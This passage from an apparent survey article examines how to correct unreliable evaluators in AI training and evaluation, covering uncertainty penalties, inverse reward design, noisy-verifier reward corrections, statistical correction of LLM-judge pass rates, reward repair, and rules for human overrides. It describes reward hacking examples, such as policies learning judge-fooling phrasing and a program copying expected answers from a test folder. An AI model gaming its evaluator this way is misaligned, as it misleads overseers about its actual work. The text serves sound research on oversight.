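| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, using the cautious score added 9.6 points at 512 answers. Most of that gain came from the penalty, which did nearly as well without the reward model. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model's score. The cautious score may therefore only partly correct for an evaluator that has become misleading. An overseer who found that the evaluator's score made results worse would do better to drop it.

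The predictor has to be reasonably good, but larger predictors, which matched the hidden states more closely, gave slightly lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. The choice of target mattered more. When the researchers replaced the reward model's hidden states with the outputs of a random network, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best caution setting in the same test.

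Caution can catch some errors that a whole ensemble shares, since it doesn't depend on the members disagreeing. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. About 8% of the original answers were already lists, so a single list wasn't unusual. The trained policy wrote lists half the time, which was unusual, but a penalty on individual answers can't detect how often a policy writes them.

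### A stated reward as evidence

These methods share an older idea, that a reward is reliable only in situations like those it was designed for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for robots whose reward function a person writes by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

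Inverse reward design treats the function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behavior in the training environment)

where β now describes how skilled a designer Alice is. By Bayes' rule, the robot can work backwards from the stated reward to the probable true ones. Suppose that lava's true value might be −10, 0 or +10 points. The training maps had no lava, so all three possibilities lead to the same behavior there, and Alice's choice gives no evidence between them. If a route through one patch of lava saves 2 points of travel, the average over the three possibilities favors the route. A robot that plans for the worst case expects a net loss of 8 points and goes around.

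Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps in which 5% of the ground was lava. Their robot reliably avoided the lava when its inputs identified each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each patch, none of which directly indicated lava. It still mostly avoided the lava, but did less well when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier labelled some lava as a target.

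A reward model's comparisons correspond to Alice's training maps, and the minimum rule corresponds to the robot's worst-case planning. But inverse reward design covers every reward function in a chosen set that fits the training situations, including those that penalize lava, while an ensemble contains only the few functions that training happened to produce. A reward model whose scores don't depend on lists might have fitted the human comparisons just as well, but if the ensemble has no such member, no rule for combining scores can take it into account. Inverse reward design likewise can't account for the true reward if it lies outside the chosen set, and it requires a great deal of computation for complex tasks.

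### What pessimism costs

The robot that avoids lava would also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The training maps provide no way to tell an unknown danger from an unknown benefit, and worst-case planning treats both as dangers. Similarly, a penalty for disagreement or unfamiliarity lowers the score of a new kind of answer whether it is excellent or bad.

How much these rules lose depends on how often doubtful answers turn out to be excellent. Suppose D deserves either 6.0 or 0.2, while C certainly deserves 1.8. D is the better choice on average if the chance that it deserves 6.0 is above 28%. The minimum and variance rules choose C however high that chance is, because they use only the three scores. Choosing this way may still be right where a bad choice does lasting damage, as with the lava, but it is a poor way to pick the best of many draft essays.

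The mathematics also allows uncertainty to raise a score. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, with the signs reversed, from a Bayesian argument that has no adversary. Under this formula, D gets 4.94 at β = 1. They argue for the pessimistic version because of the danger of reward hacking, so their argument is weaker where that danger is smaller.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about whether discounting uncertain scores loses excellent answers. The tests of caution marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so a brilliant solution counted no more than a routine one. In one published example, the reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th out of 1,000 and the cautious score ranked it first, but that solution was good in a familiar way. A task where the best work is often unusual, such as writing fiction or proving new theorems, would be a harder test.

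Marking down good outputs because the evaluator is unsure of them may do less harm in policy training than in best-of-n selection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that outputs the starting policy is very unlikely to produce have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training, so marking down a very rare, excellent output would change little. The paper also shows that a low score for a mediocre output can speed up learning, since mediocre outputs can draw the policy toward them and keep it from better ones for a long time. However, a penalty for uncertainty doesn't target mediocre outputs, so it would bring this benefit only by chance.

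Developers can also reduce the influence of a doubtful score without treating it as low. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how uncertain each score is and reweights the advantages in GRPO accordingly. It reports less reward hacking and better policies than standard GRPO on three sets of preference data. If D's advantage gets a smaller weight, training pushes less towards D but doesn't push away from it. This is less effective than the variance rule if D is bad, but much less harmful if D is excellent.

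An agent that can't tell whether an unknown thing is lava or gold can ask a person. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had an agent ask its designer to choose between a few reward functions at a time. Suppose Alice uses an assistant to buy flights. She has shown that she dislikes stopovers but has never had to choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one, so the assistant asks her about that choice. In simulations, after as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design, and questions chosen for their expected information did better still. The designer was also simulated and followed the method's own assumptions, which real people may not.

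Choosing which questions to ask human graders also requires a good estimate of the evaluator's uncertainty. Gleave and Irving used disagreement within their ensemble to choose 4,096 summary comparisons for human labeling, but the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

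## Re-grading and statistical correction

Caps and discounts only adjust scores that an evaluator has already given. An overseer can also bring in a more trustworthy second judgment, such as a careful person's. Re-grading uses that judgment to give a single output a new score. Statistical correction compares the two judgments on a sample of outputs to estimate how often the evaluator errs, then adjusts the average score accordingly.

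Suppose an LLM judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers, and a human check of a sample shows that it passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. The true pass rate is then about 50%, because the judge would pass 450 of 500 good answers and 150 of 500 bad ones. But nobody knows which 150 of the 600 passes are mistakes, so any one pass has a 75% chance of being right. To find all the mistakes, people would have to re-grade the 600 passes and also the 400 failures, which include 50 good answers. The corrected average is enough to compare two models, but not to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

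### Rewards that are right on average

A policy learns from the combined effect of many rewards, so it may be enough for the rewards to be right on average. In that case, training would not need individual outputs to be re-graded, even though it rewards them one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to verifiers that give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It describes a verifier by its false-positive rate (FP), the share of bad answers it passes, and its false-negative rate (FN), the share of good answers it fails.

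A good answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a bad one earns FP. Subtracting FP from every reward brings the average for bad answers to 0 and leaves good answers with 1 − FP − FN. Dividing by that amount brings the average for good answers to 1:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

The formula requires the false positive and false negative rates to add up to less than 1, which means that the verifier passes good answers more often than bad ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, which Cai and colleagues used in most of their simulations, a pass becomes 1.286 and a failure −0.143. A good answer then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The correction doesn't fix individual mistakes, so a good answer that the verifier rejected still gets −0.143. It also amplifies random variation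 when the verifier is poor. If both rates are 0.4, a pass becomes 3 and a failure −2.

The correction does less than it seems to, because under the paper's assumptions uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction on average. Good answers earn 0.7 points more than bad ones instead of a full point, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update. Uncorrected rewards therefore push the policy with 70% of the proper strength, and the correction restores the full strength relative to the KL penalty.

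In standard GRPO, even this benefit disappears, because applying the same shift and rescaling to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues point this out and divide by a fixed scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

Their second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a weight:

weight of a pass = FN

weight of a failure = FN − 1

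With a false-negative rate of 0.2, a pass gets +0.2 and a failure −0.8. Good answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and bad ones average −0.7 if the false-positive rate is 0.1. Making bad answers less likely makes good ones more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The false-positive rate changes only the strength of the correction.

The forward weight is the observed reward minus a fixed baseline of 1 − FN, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

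In one simulation, the researchers made the verifier's errors depend on the answer's format. The verifier passed 20% of wrong answers. It failed 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in risky formats, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the first correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The theory doesn't predict so large a gap. The corrected runs also dropped the division by the group's standard deviation, which the uncorrected run presumably kept, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the error rates.

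Neither correction protects against a phrase that makes the verifier more likely to pass bad answers. Suppose the verifier passes 10% of bad answers overall but half of those that begin "Let's solve this problem step by step". With the corrected rewards above, a bad answer with this opening gets 0.57 points on average instead of 0, so the policy learns to use the phrase. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which similar openings produced false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% in LLM judges. They recommend combining the correction with a verifier that is less susceptible to such phrases.

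### Appeals against rejection

To use the forward correction, developers must know how often the verifier rejects correct answers. Rule-based verifiers often reject them because they may not recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that such a verifier had rejected were correct.

One method uses appeals to estimate how often a grading rule rejects good answers. The rule compares each final answer with a reference answer, and TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks a random tenth of the rejections. If the rule passes 400 answers and rejects 600, TinyV rechecks about 60. If it overturns 10 of those, about 100 of the 600 rejected answers are probably good, and the estimated false-negative rate is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. The estimate assumes that every answer the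 rule passed is good. The appeals can't reveal false positives because TinyV rechecks only rejected answers.

The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percent, for four models and four ways of rewarding them.

| Model | Untrained | Rule | LLM judge | Rule and appeals | Rule, appeals and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
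| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone, which were meant to rescue good answers, did worse than the rule alone on three of the four models. A likely reason is that TinyV also overturned some correct rejections. The LLM judge was a worse source of rewards than the rule for every model and left Llama worse than before training. Each wrong acceptance rewards the policy for a bad answer, while a missed good answer does less harm if the policy produces other good answers that pass.

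Appeals with the forward correction had the highest average for all four models. But the rule alone did slightly better for two of them when measured by whether at least one of eight answers was right. The paper's appendices are also inconsistent about whether the overturned answers got their reward back in this version or only helped to estimate the error rate. The experiment therefore supports the combined method better than it supports any one part.

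### Correcting a pass rate

In measurement, the average is what the overseer wants, so a statistical correction suits it better. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It describes the judge by its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails. (Viswanathan and colleagues use "specificity" for something else, the ability to recognize ties.) A judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so

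pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the example of 1,000 answers has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Correcting its pass rate of 0.60 gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. Since specificity is 1 − FP and sensitivity is 1 − FN, this equals the average of the corrected rewards that Cai and colleagues use in training.

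This judge would pass 30% of the answers from a model that is always wrong and 90% from one that is always right. Its raw pass rate therefore overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. It also understates progress, since a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 6 points.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. The overseer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.50 ± 0.10. About three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so running the judge on a million more answers would only reduce the margin to 0.09.

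People could instead grade 200 of the test answers and ignore the judge, which would give a margin of only 0.07. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than human grades alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited test answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

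### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference can make better use of the calibration labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the test answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the calibration answers, without estimating the two error rates. Suppose people pass 100 of 200 calibration answers and the judge passes 120. The judge's pass rate is then too high by 0.10. If its pass rate on the test answers is 0.60, the corrected rate is again 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

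A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

accuracy = human pass rate on calibration answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on test answers − judge's pass rate on calibration answers)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge's scores. At λ = 1, the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores at all. In this example, λ = 0.52 minimizes the variance.

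Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of these methods when the calibration answers are a random sample. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following margins for 200 calibration answers and 1,000 test answers. In this example, every method estimates accuracy at 0.50.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
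| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±0.103 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.068 |
| PPI++ | ±0.057 |

With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 290 human labels would alone. The sensitivity–specificity correction does worst because it divides by 0.6, which magnifies chance errors in the pass rate and in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail grades, no standard estimator that uses only these data and assumes random sampling can beat PPI++ with the best λ.

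They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each calibration set had only about 40 to 50 votes. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity–specificity correction. An interval 0.96 wide covers almost the whole range of possible win rates. The human votes alone would have given widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 by the usual formula, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance.

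The sensitivity–specificity correction has an advantage when the human-labelled answers come from a different source than the test answers. Suppose people graded the answers of an older model, which was right 80% of the time. The judge would have passed 78% of those answers, so it looks slightly too strict. Prediction-powered inference would then raise a new model's pass rate from 0.60 to 0.62, and PPI++ would raise it to about 0.72, although the true figure is 0.50. The sensitivity–specificity correction would still give 0.50, because the judge's two error rates haven't changed. It requires only that those rates be the same for both models, whereas prediction-powered inference needs the labelled answers to have the same mix of good and bad as the test answers.

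### A judge calibrated on the wrong model

That second assumption makes the older formula attractive to developers who test many models, because they could calibrate a judge once and reuse the result. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reuse can lead to confident conclusions in the wrong direction. He summarizes a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction divides by J, so J determines how much a mismatch grows.

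Suppose the judge passes 30% of one model's bad answers but 40% of another's, because the second model writes more persuasively. If half of the second model's answers are good, its pass rate is 0.65 instead of 0.60, and the correction based on the first model estimates its accuracy as 0.58. The correction enlarges the error from 5 points to 8 when J is 0.6, and would enlarge it to 25 if J were 0.2.

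Fiedler found this problem with real answers to the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, largely because it marked too many of Gemma's wrong answers as correct. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
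| --- | --- | --- |
| (True lead) | +0.048 | – |
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Sensitivity–specificity, one shared calibration set | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Sensitivity–specificity, a set for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, a set for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

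Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the models, before sharing calibration. In biology, both checks would have given warning. In mathematics they gave much less warning, because J was moderate for both models and the difference could have been zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two were practically tied. Checking J also requires labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labelling. Sharing a calibration set under PPI++ doesn't avoid this, because Fiedler shows that PPI++ would have to become the sensitivity–specificity formula to stay unbiased.

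### Repairing the evaluator

Correcting an average leaves the evaluator unchanged, so it will keep making the same mistakes. Researchers can also use trusted judgments to repair the evaluator itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for reward functions that people write by hand. In one of its examples, a designer rewards cars for a high average speed to improve traffic flow, and the cars learn to block the highway's on-ramps.

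Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's function and adds a learned correction to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Pair its behavior with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre but doesn't exploit the same flaw.
3. Ask people which behavior in each pair they prefer.
4. Adjust the correction to fit their choices, and start again.

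A choice between two behaviors doesn't show which score was wrong. If people prefer answer C, scored 1.8, to answer D, scored 6.0, ordinary training on preferences could raise C or lower D. Two extra terms in the loss limit the correction. The first keeps it near zero for pairs that the original function ranked correctly. For pairs that the function ranked wrongly, the second keeps the correction near zero for the preferred behavior, so the change falls mainly on the behavior that scored too high. In this example, the correction might lower D to 0.8 and leave C at 1.8, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a grader prefers C.

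This makes sense if the original function's mistake is mostly to score behavior too high, as in most known cases of reward hacking. It would be the wrong correction for good behavior that scored too low. The method therefore weakens both terms over successive rounds, so later preferences can also raise scores.

On a set of benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method outperformed both learning a reward function from scratch and other ways of modifying the original, using substantially fewer preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, for a variant of the method, the total loss from choosing policies worse than the best one grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes, among other things, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The benchmark tasks, such as driving, involve long sequences of actions, so the results may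 not carry over to language models.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, repair a language reward model without collecting new human judgments. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. A policy trained on the original preferences generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, REFORM considers only tokens that are likely under this policy and, with some allowance for fluency, picks the one that the reward model scores lowest. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find bad answers with undeservedly high scores, REFORM uses a second policy, trained on the reversed preferences, and picks high-scoring tokens instead.

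REFORM creates new answers for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks with the greatest confidence, since earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence. It keeps only the new answers that the model ranks wrongly, such as a supposedly good answer that scores below the original bad one. Developers then retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs together.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with Mistral 7B on two safety datasets, of 42,537 and 75,077 comparisons. REFORM was better at finding undeserved low scores than two other methods, random changes to the text and prompts based on known attributes, and about as good at finding undeserved high scores. On average, padding, capital letters, repetition and deliberate misspellings misled the repaired models less, and the models remained about as accurate on ordinary comparisons. The researchers also report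 that policies trained with the repaired models kept their quality.

### How many labels, and what if they are wrong?

| Method | Trusted labels it needs | Effect of mistaken labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-grading | One for each output | That output gets the wrong score |
| Forward correction with appeals | Reference answers, and an LLM's verdict on a tenth of rejections | A wrong error rate, and possibly rewards for bad answers |
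| Sensitivity–specificity correction | One set per judge, or one per model if the judge's errors vary | Every result that relies on the set is wrong |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of each model's answers | The estimate copies the graders' average error |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | New comparisons in each round | A flaw survives, or good behavior loses points |
| REFORM | None beyond the original comparisons | The reward model unlearns correct judgments |

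The forward correction should tolerate a somewhat inaccurate error rate. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, the true false-negative rate was 0.2, and accuracy hardly changed when they set the assumed rate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The first correction got worse when they overstated the rates. If 4 of TinyV's 10 successful appeals in the earlier example were mistakes, the true rate would be 13% instead of 20%, an error within the range they tested. Rewarding those four answers would be more worrying than the wrong rate.

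Labelling errors can make the sensitivity–specificity correction exaggerate the difference between two models and make prediction-powered inference understate it. If graders mislabel a random 10% of a calibration set that is half good and half bad, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.64. The sensitivity–specificity correction then estimates a true accuracy of 80% as 87.5%, and one of 20% as 12.5%. Prediction-powered inference, using labels with the same error rate for each model's own answers, gives 74% and 26%, because it estimates the share of answers that the graders would pass. More labels of the same quality would narrow both methods' confidence intervals but would not correct these errors.

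When a grader misjudges a pair in reward repair, the harm depends on whether the original reward function ranked that pair correctly. If the function scored answer D too high and the grader also wrongly prefers D to C, the pair appears to confirm the function, and the loss then prevents the repair from correcting D's score. If the function ranked two behaviors correctly and the grader reverses them, the repair lowers the better one's score.

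REFORM is the method most vulnerable to wrong labels, because it assumes its labels. It counts an answer as good if the policy trained to write good answers produced it, but that policy can also write bad ones, especially when REFORM steers it towards low scores. REFORM then keeps only the answers on which the reward model disagrees with the assumed label, which raises the share of wrong labels. For example, if 5% of the supposedly good answers were bad, and the reward model gave low scores to 90% of those and to 20% of the good ones, about 19% of the answers REFORM keeps would be mislabeled. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to assess how often the answers kept their intended quality, and they suggest having people label the new pairs as well. This would cost little compared with labeling the original data, since only about 5% of the pairs are new.

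None of these methods can detect a bias that the trusted graders share with the evaluator. If they share one, calibration makes the evaluator look accurate, and preference-based repair does not remove the bias.

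## When an override is justified

An override makes matters worse if the score was right, so overseers need a reason to trust their own judgment over the evaluator's. They should know something relevant that the score doesn't reflect, and they should expect to fix more scores than they spoil. Their objection should rest on the standard that the score was meant to measure, not on dislike of the result. They should also settle the rules for overriding before they see the results, apply them to high and low scores alike, and keep a record.

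### Knowing something the score left out

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did at least as well. But he also described a case in which a formula should be overridden. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home.

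A formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema can be good and still miss a broken leg, because broken legs are too rare to have influenced it. Overriding the formula is justified in that case because the broken leg is easy to verify and clearly affects whether the person will go. Scores for an AI system's work can have similar exceptions. If a program passes all its tests and the overseer finds that it copied the expected answers from a file in the test folder, the overseer knows something decisive that the tests didn't measure. An overseer who rereads a high-scoring essay and finds it a little dull has only weighed the same evidence differently, and that second opinion may be better or worse than the first.

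The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that statistics about a group could not settle what one member would do. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that further facts about the person could change the figure. But every case is unique in some way, so an overseer can't use uniqueness alone to decide which predictions to override.

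People who are free to override a formula tend to do so too often. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they could see the rule's conclusion. For inexperienced clinicians, the figures were 63% and 68%. Both groups would have done better to copy the rule every time. Dawes and colleagues conclude that clinicians find too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber their good ones.

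Grove and Meehl likewise reported in 1996 that only 8 of 136 studies favored clinicians over formulas. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, a work of philosophy, concludes from such results that people should ignore certain kinds of evidence against a successful prediction rule, even when that evidence is attractive, except in extreme cases.

This advice needs qualifying when the score is for an AI system's output. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a passage from Meehl's book saying that nearly all the early studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis. Nobody can check such outcomes in advance, whereas a reviewer of AI output can often run a program or check a proof. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found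 excessive distrust of algorithms in forecasting, and excessive trust, known as automation bias, in tasks where people could in principle find out the answer. Reviewers of AI outputs may therefore be more likely to accept a bad score than to reject a good one.

The other qualification is that training can make a rare fault common. A formula that ignores broken legs doesn't make the professor more likely to break his, but a policy can learn to exploit whatever its evaluator ignores. A fault that was rare at the start of a run may therefore appear in most outputs by the end. The evaluator's good record on older outputs is then a weak reason to leave its scores alone.

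### Fixing more than the review breaks

Even a reviewer with good information makes mistakes. For pass-or-fail scores, three quantities determine whether a review does more good than harm:

e = share of scores that are wrong

f = share of wrong scores that the reviewer fixes

h = share of correct scores that the reviewer wrongly reverses

The review fixes e × f of all the scores and spoils (1 − e) × h of them. It reduces the number of errors if

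e × f > (1 − e) × h

which is the same as e > h/(f + h). The table shows what happens to 1,000 scores if the reviewer fixes 80% of the errors and wrongly reverses 10% of the correct scores.

| Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct scores reversed | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| 111 (11.1%) | 89 | 89 | 111 |
| 400 (40%) | 320 | 60 | 140 |

The same reviewer more than doubles the errors of a good evaluator and removes almost two thirds of a bad one's. The reviewer breaks even when the evaluator's error rate is one in nine. An accurate evaluator makes few errors, so even a reviewer who catches four in five of them has far more chances to spoil a correct score than to fix a wrong one.

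Each override of a pass-or-fail score either fixes an error or creates one, so the rule simplifies to requiring that more than half of the overrides be right. In the table, 30% of overrides are right when the error rate is 5%, and 84% are right when it is 40%. An overseer can check whether the rule is met without knowing e, f or h by having someone trustworthy examine a random sample of past overrides.

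The clinicians who diagnosed brain dysfunction failed this test. The rule was wrong in 17% of cases, and the experienced clinicians who saw its conclusions were wrong in 25%. If they fixed half of the rule's errors, they must also have reversed about a fifth of its correct conclusions.

A reviewer needn't be more accurate than the evaluator to improve its scores. A reviewer who regraded everything and was right 90% of the time would fix 90% of errors but reverse 10% of correct scores, so the review would help only if the evaluator was wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose instead that the reviewer overrides only broken-leg cases, where they know a decisive fact the evaluator missed, and that this fixes 10% of errors and spoils one correct score in a thousand. The review then helps if the evaluator is wrong more than about 1% of the time. With 50 errors in 1,000 scores, this reviewer fixes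 five and creates about one, a small improvement because most errors aren't broken-leg cases.

Choosing which scores to review also helps. Suppose that 1,000 scores contain 50 errors, and that some warning sign, such as an unusually high score, picks out 100 scores that contain 40 of them. The reviewer from the table would fix 32 of these errors and spoil 6 correct scores, reducing the total number of errors from 50 to 24. Reviewing all 1,000 scores would take ten times as much work and raise the total to 105.

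If an undetected error does five times as much harm as a mistaken reversal, the reviewer in the table breaks even at an error rate of about 2.4%, because each correction offsets five mistaken reversals. The harm can also differ between mistaken passes and mistaken failures. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, passing bad answers seemed to do more harm than rejecting good ones. Where that is true, an overseer should be quicker to overturn a pass than a failure, and should say so before the review begins.

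### An objection that the standard supports

Reviewers can't count errors without a standard that defines them. Suppose the standard for a coding task is that the program gives correct results on all valid inputs. An overseer may fail a program that passed its tests but crashes on an empty file. Failing a program for being ugly would be a mistake, because the standard doesn't cover style. If readability matters, the developers should add it to the standard and then score all the programs again, including those they like.

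Overseers can test their motives by asking whether they would make the same decision if it helped the other side. METR passes this test because it counts cheating as failure for every developer's models. An overseer who notices cheating only when a rival's model comes first would fail the test.

When a result is surprising or unpleasant, a reviewer has good reason to look more closely, because people often notice a fault before they can describe it. That feeling is enough to justify an investigation, but an override has to rest on what the investigation finds. If the reviewer looks hard and finds no conflict with the standard, either the score should stand or the standard needs to change.

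### Rules made before the results

An overseer who has already seen the results can find a defensible reason for almost any change. Developers might review only the answers that the verifier failed, find that 30 of their new model's 1,000 answers were failed by mistake, and raise its accuracy by 3 points. Each correction would be right, but if the verifier had also passed 30 bad answers, the original accuracy would have been correct and the new figure would be 3 points too high. A rule made beforehand would have sent the same share of passes as of failures to review.

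Broken-leg cases make this condition hard to meet, because nobody can list unforeseen exceptions in advance. A rule can still specify who may override a score, what evidence they need and what happens to the score afterwards. METR, for example, sets the score for cheating runs in advance.

A record of overrides makes it possible to check whether they were right. It should include the original score, the new one, the reason, and the cases that a reviewer examined and left alone. Without those last cases, someone could calculate how many overrides were right but not how many errors the reviewer missed. A record can also show that many overrides have the same cause. If reviewers give the same verifier bug as the reason for fifty overrides, the developers should fix it.

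### Risk scores with missing inputs

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided evidence of what trained people do when a real decision depends on a wrong score. Laboratory studies can't show this, and it would be unethical to give people wrong scores on purpose. The county runs a hotline for reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate.

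In August 2016, the county gave its workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. Two statistical models use administrative records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely the hotline is to receive another report about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. A removal score of 18 or more also flags the report, and the worker then needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

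Some of the tool's inputs were wrong for a time, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores that workers had seen. They analyzed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding reports on which workers had no choice, such as those of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

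The workers did respond to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose more of the high-risk ones. Among reports whose recalculated scores warranted a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

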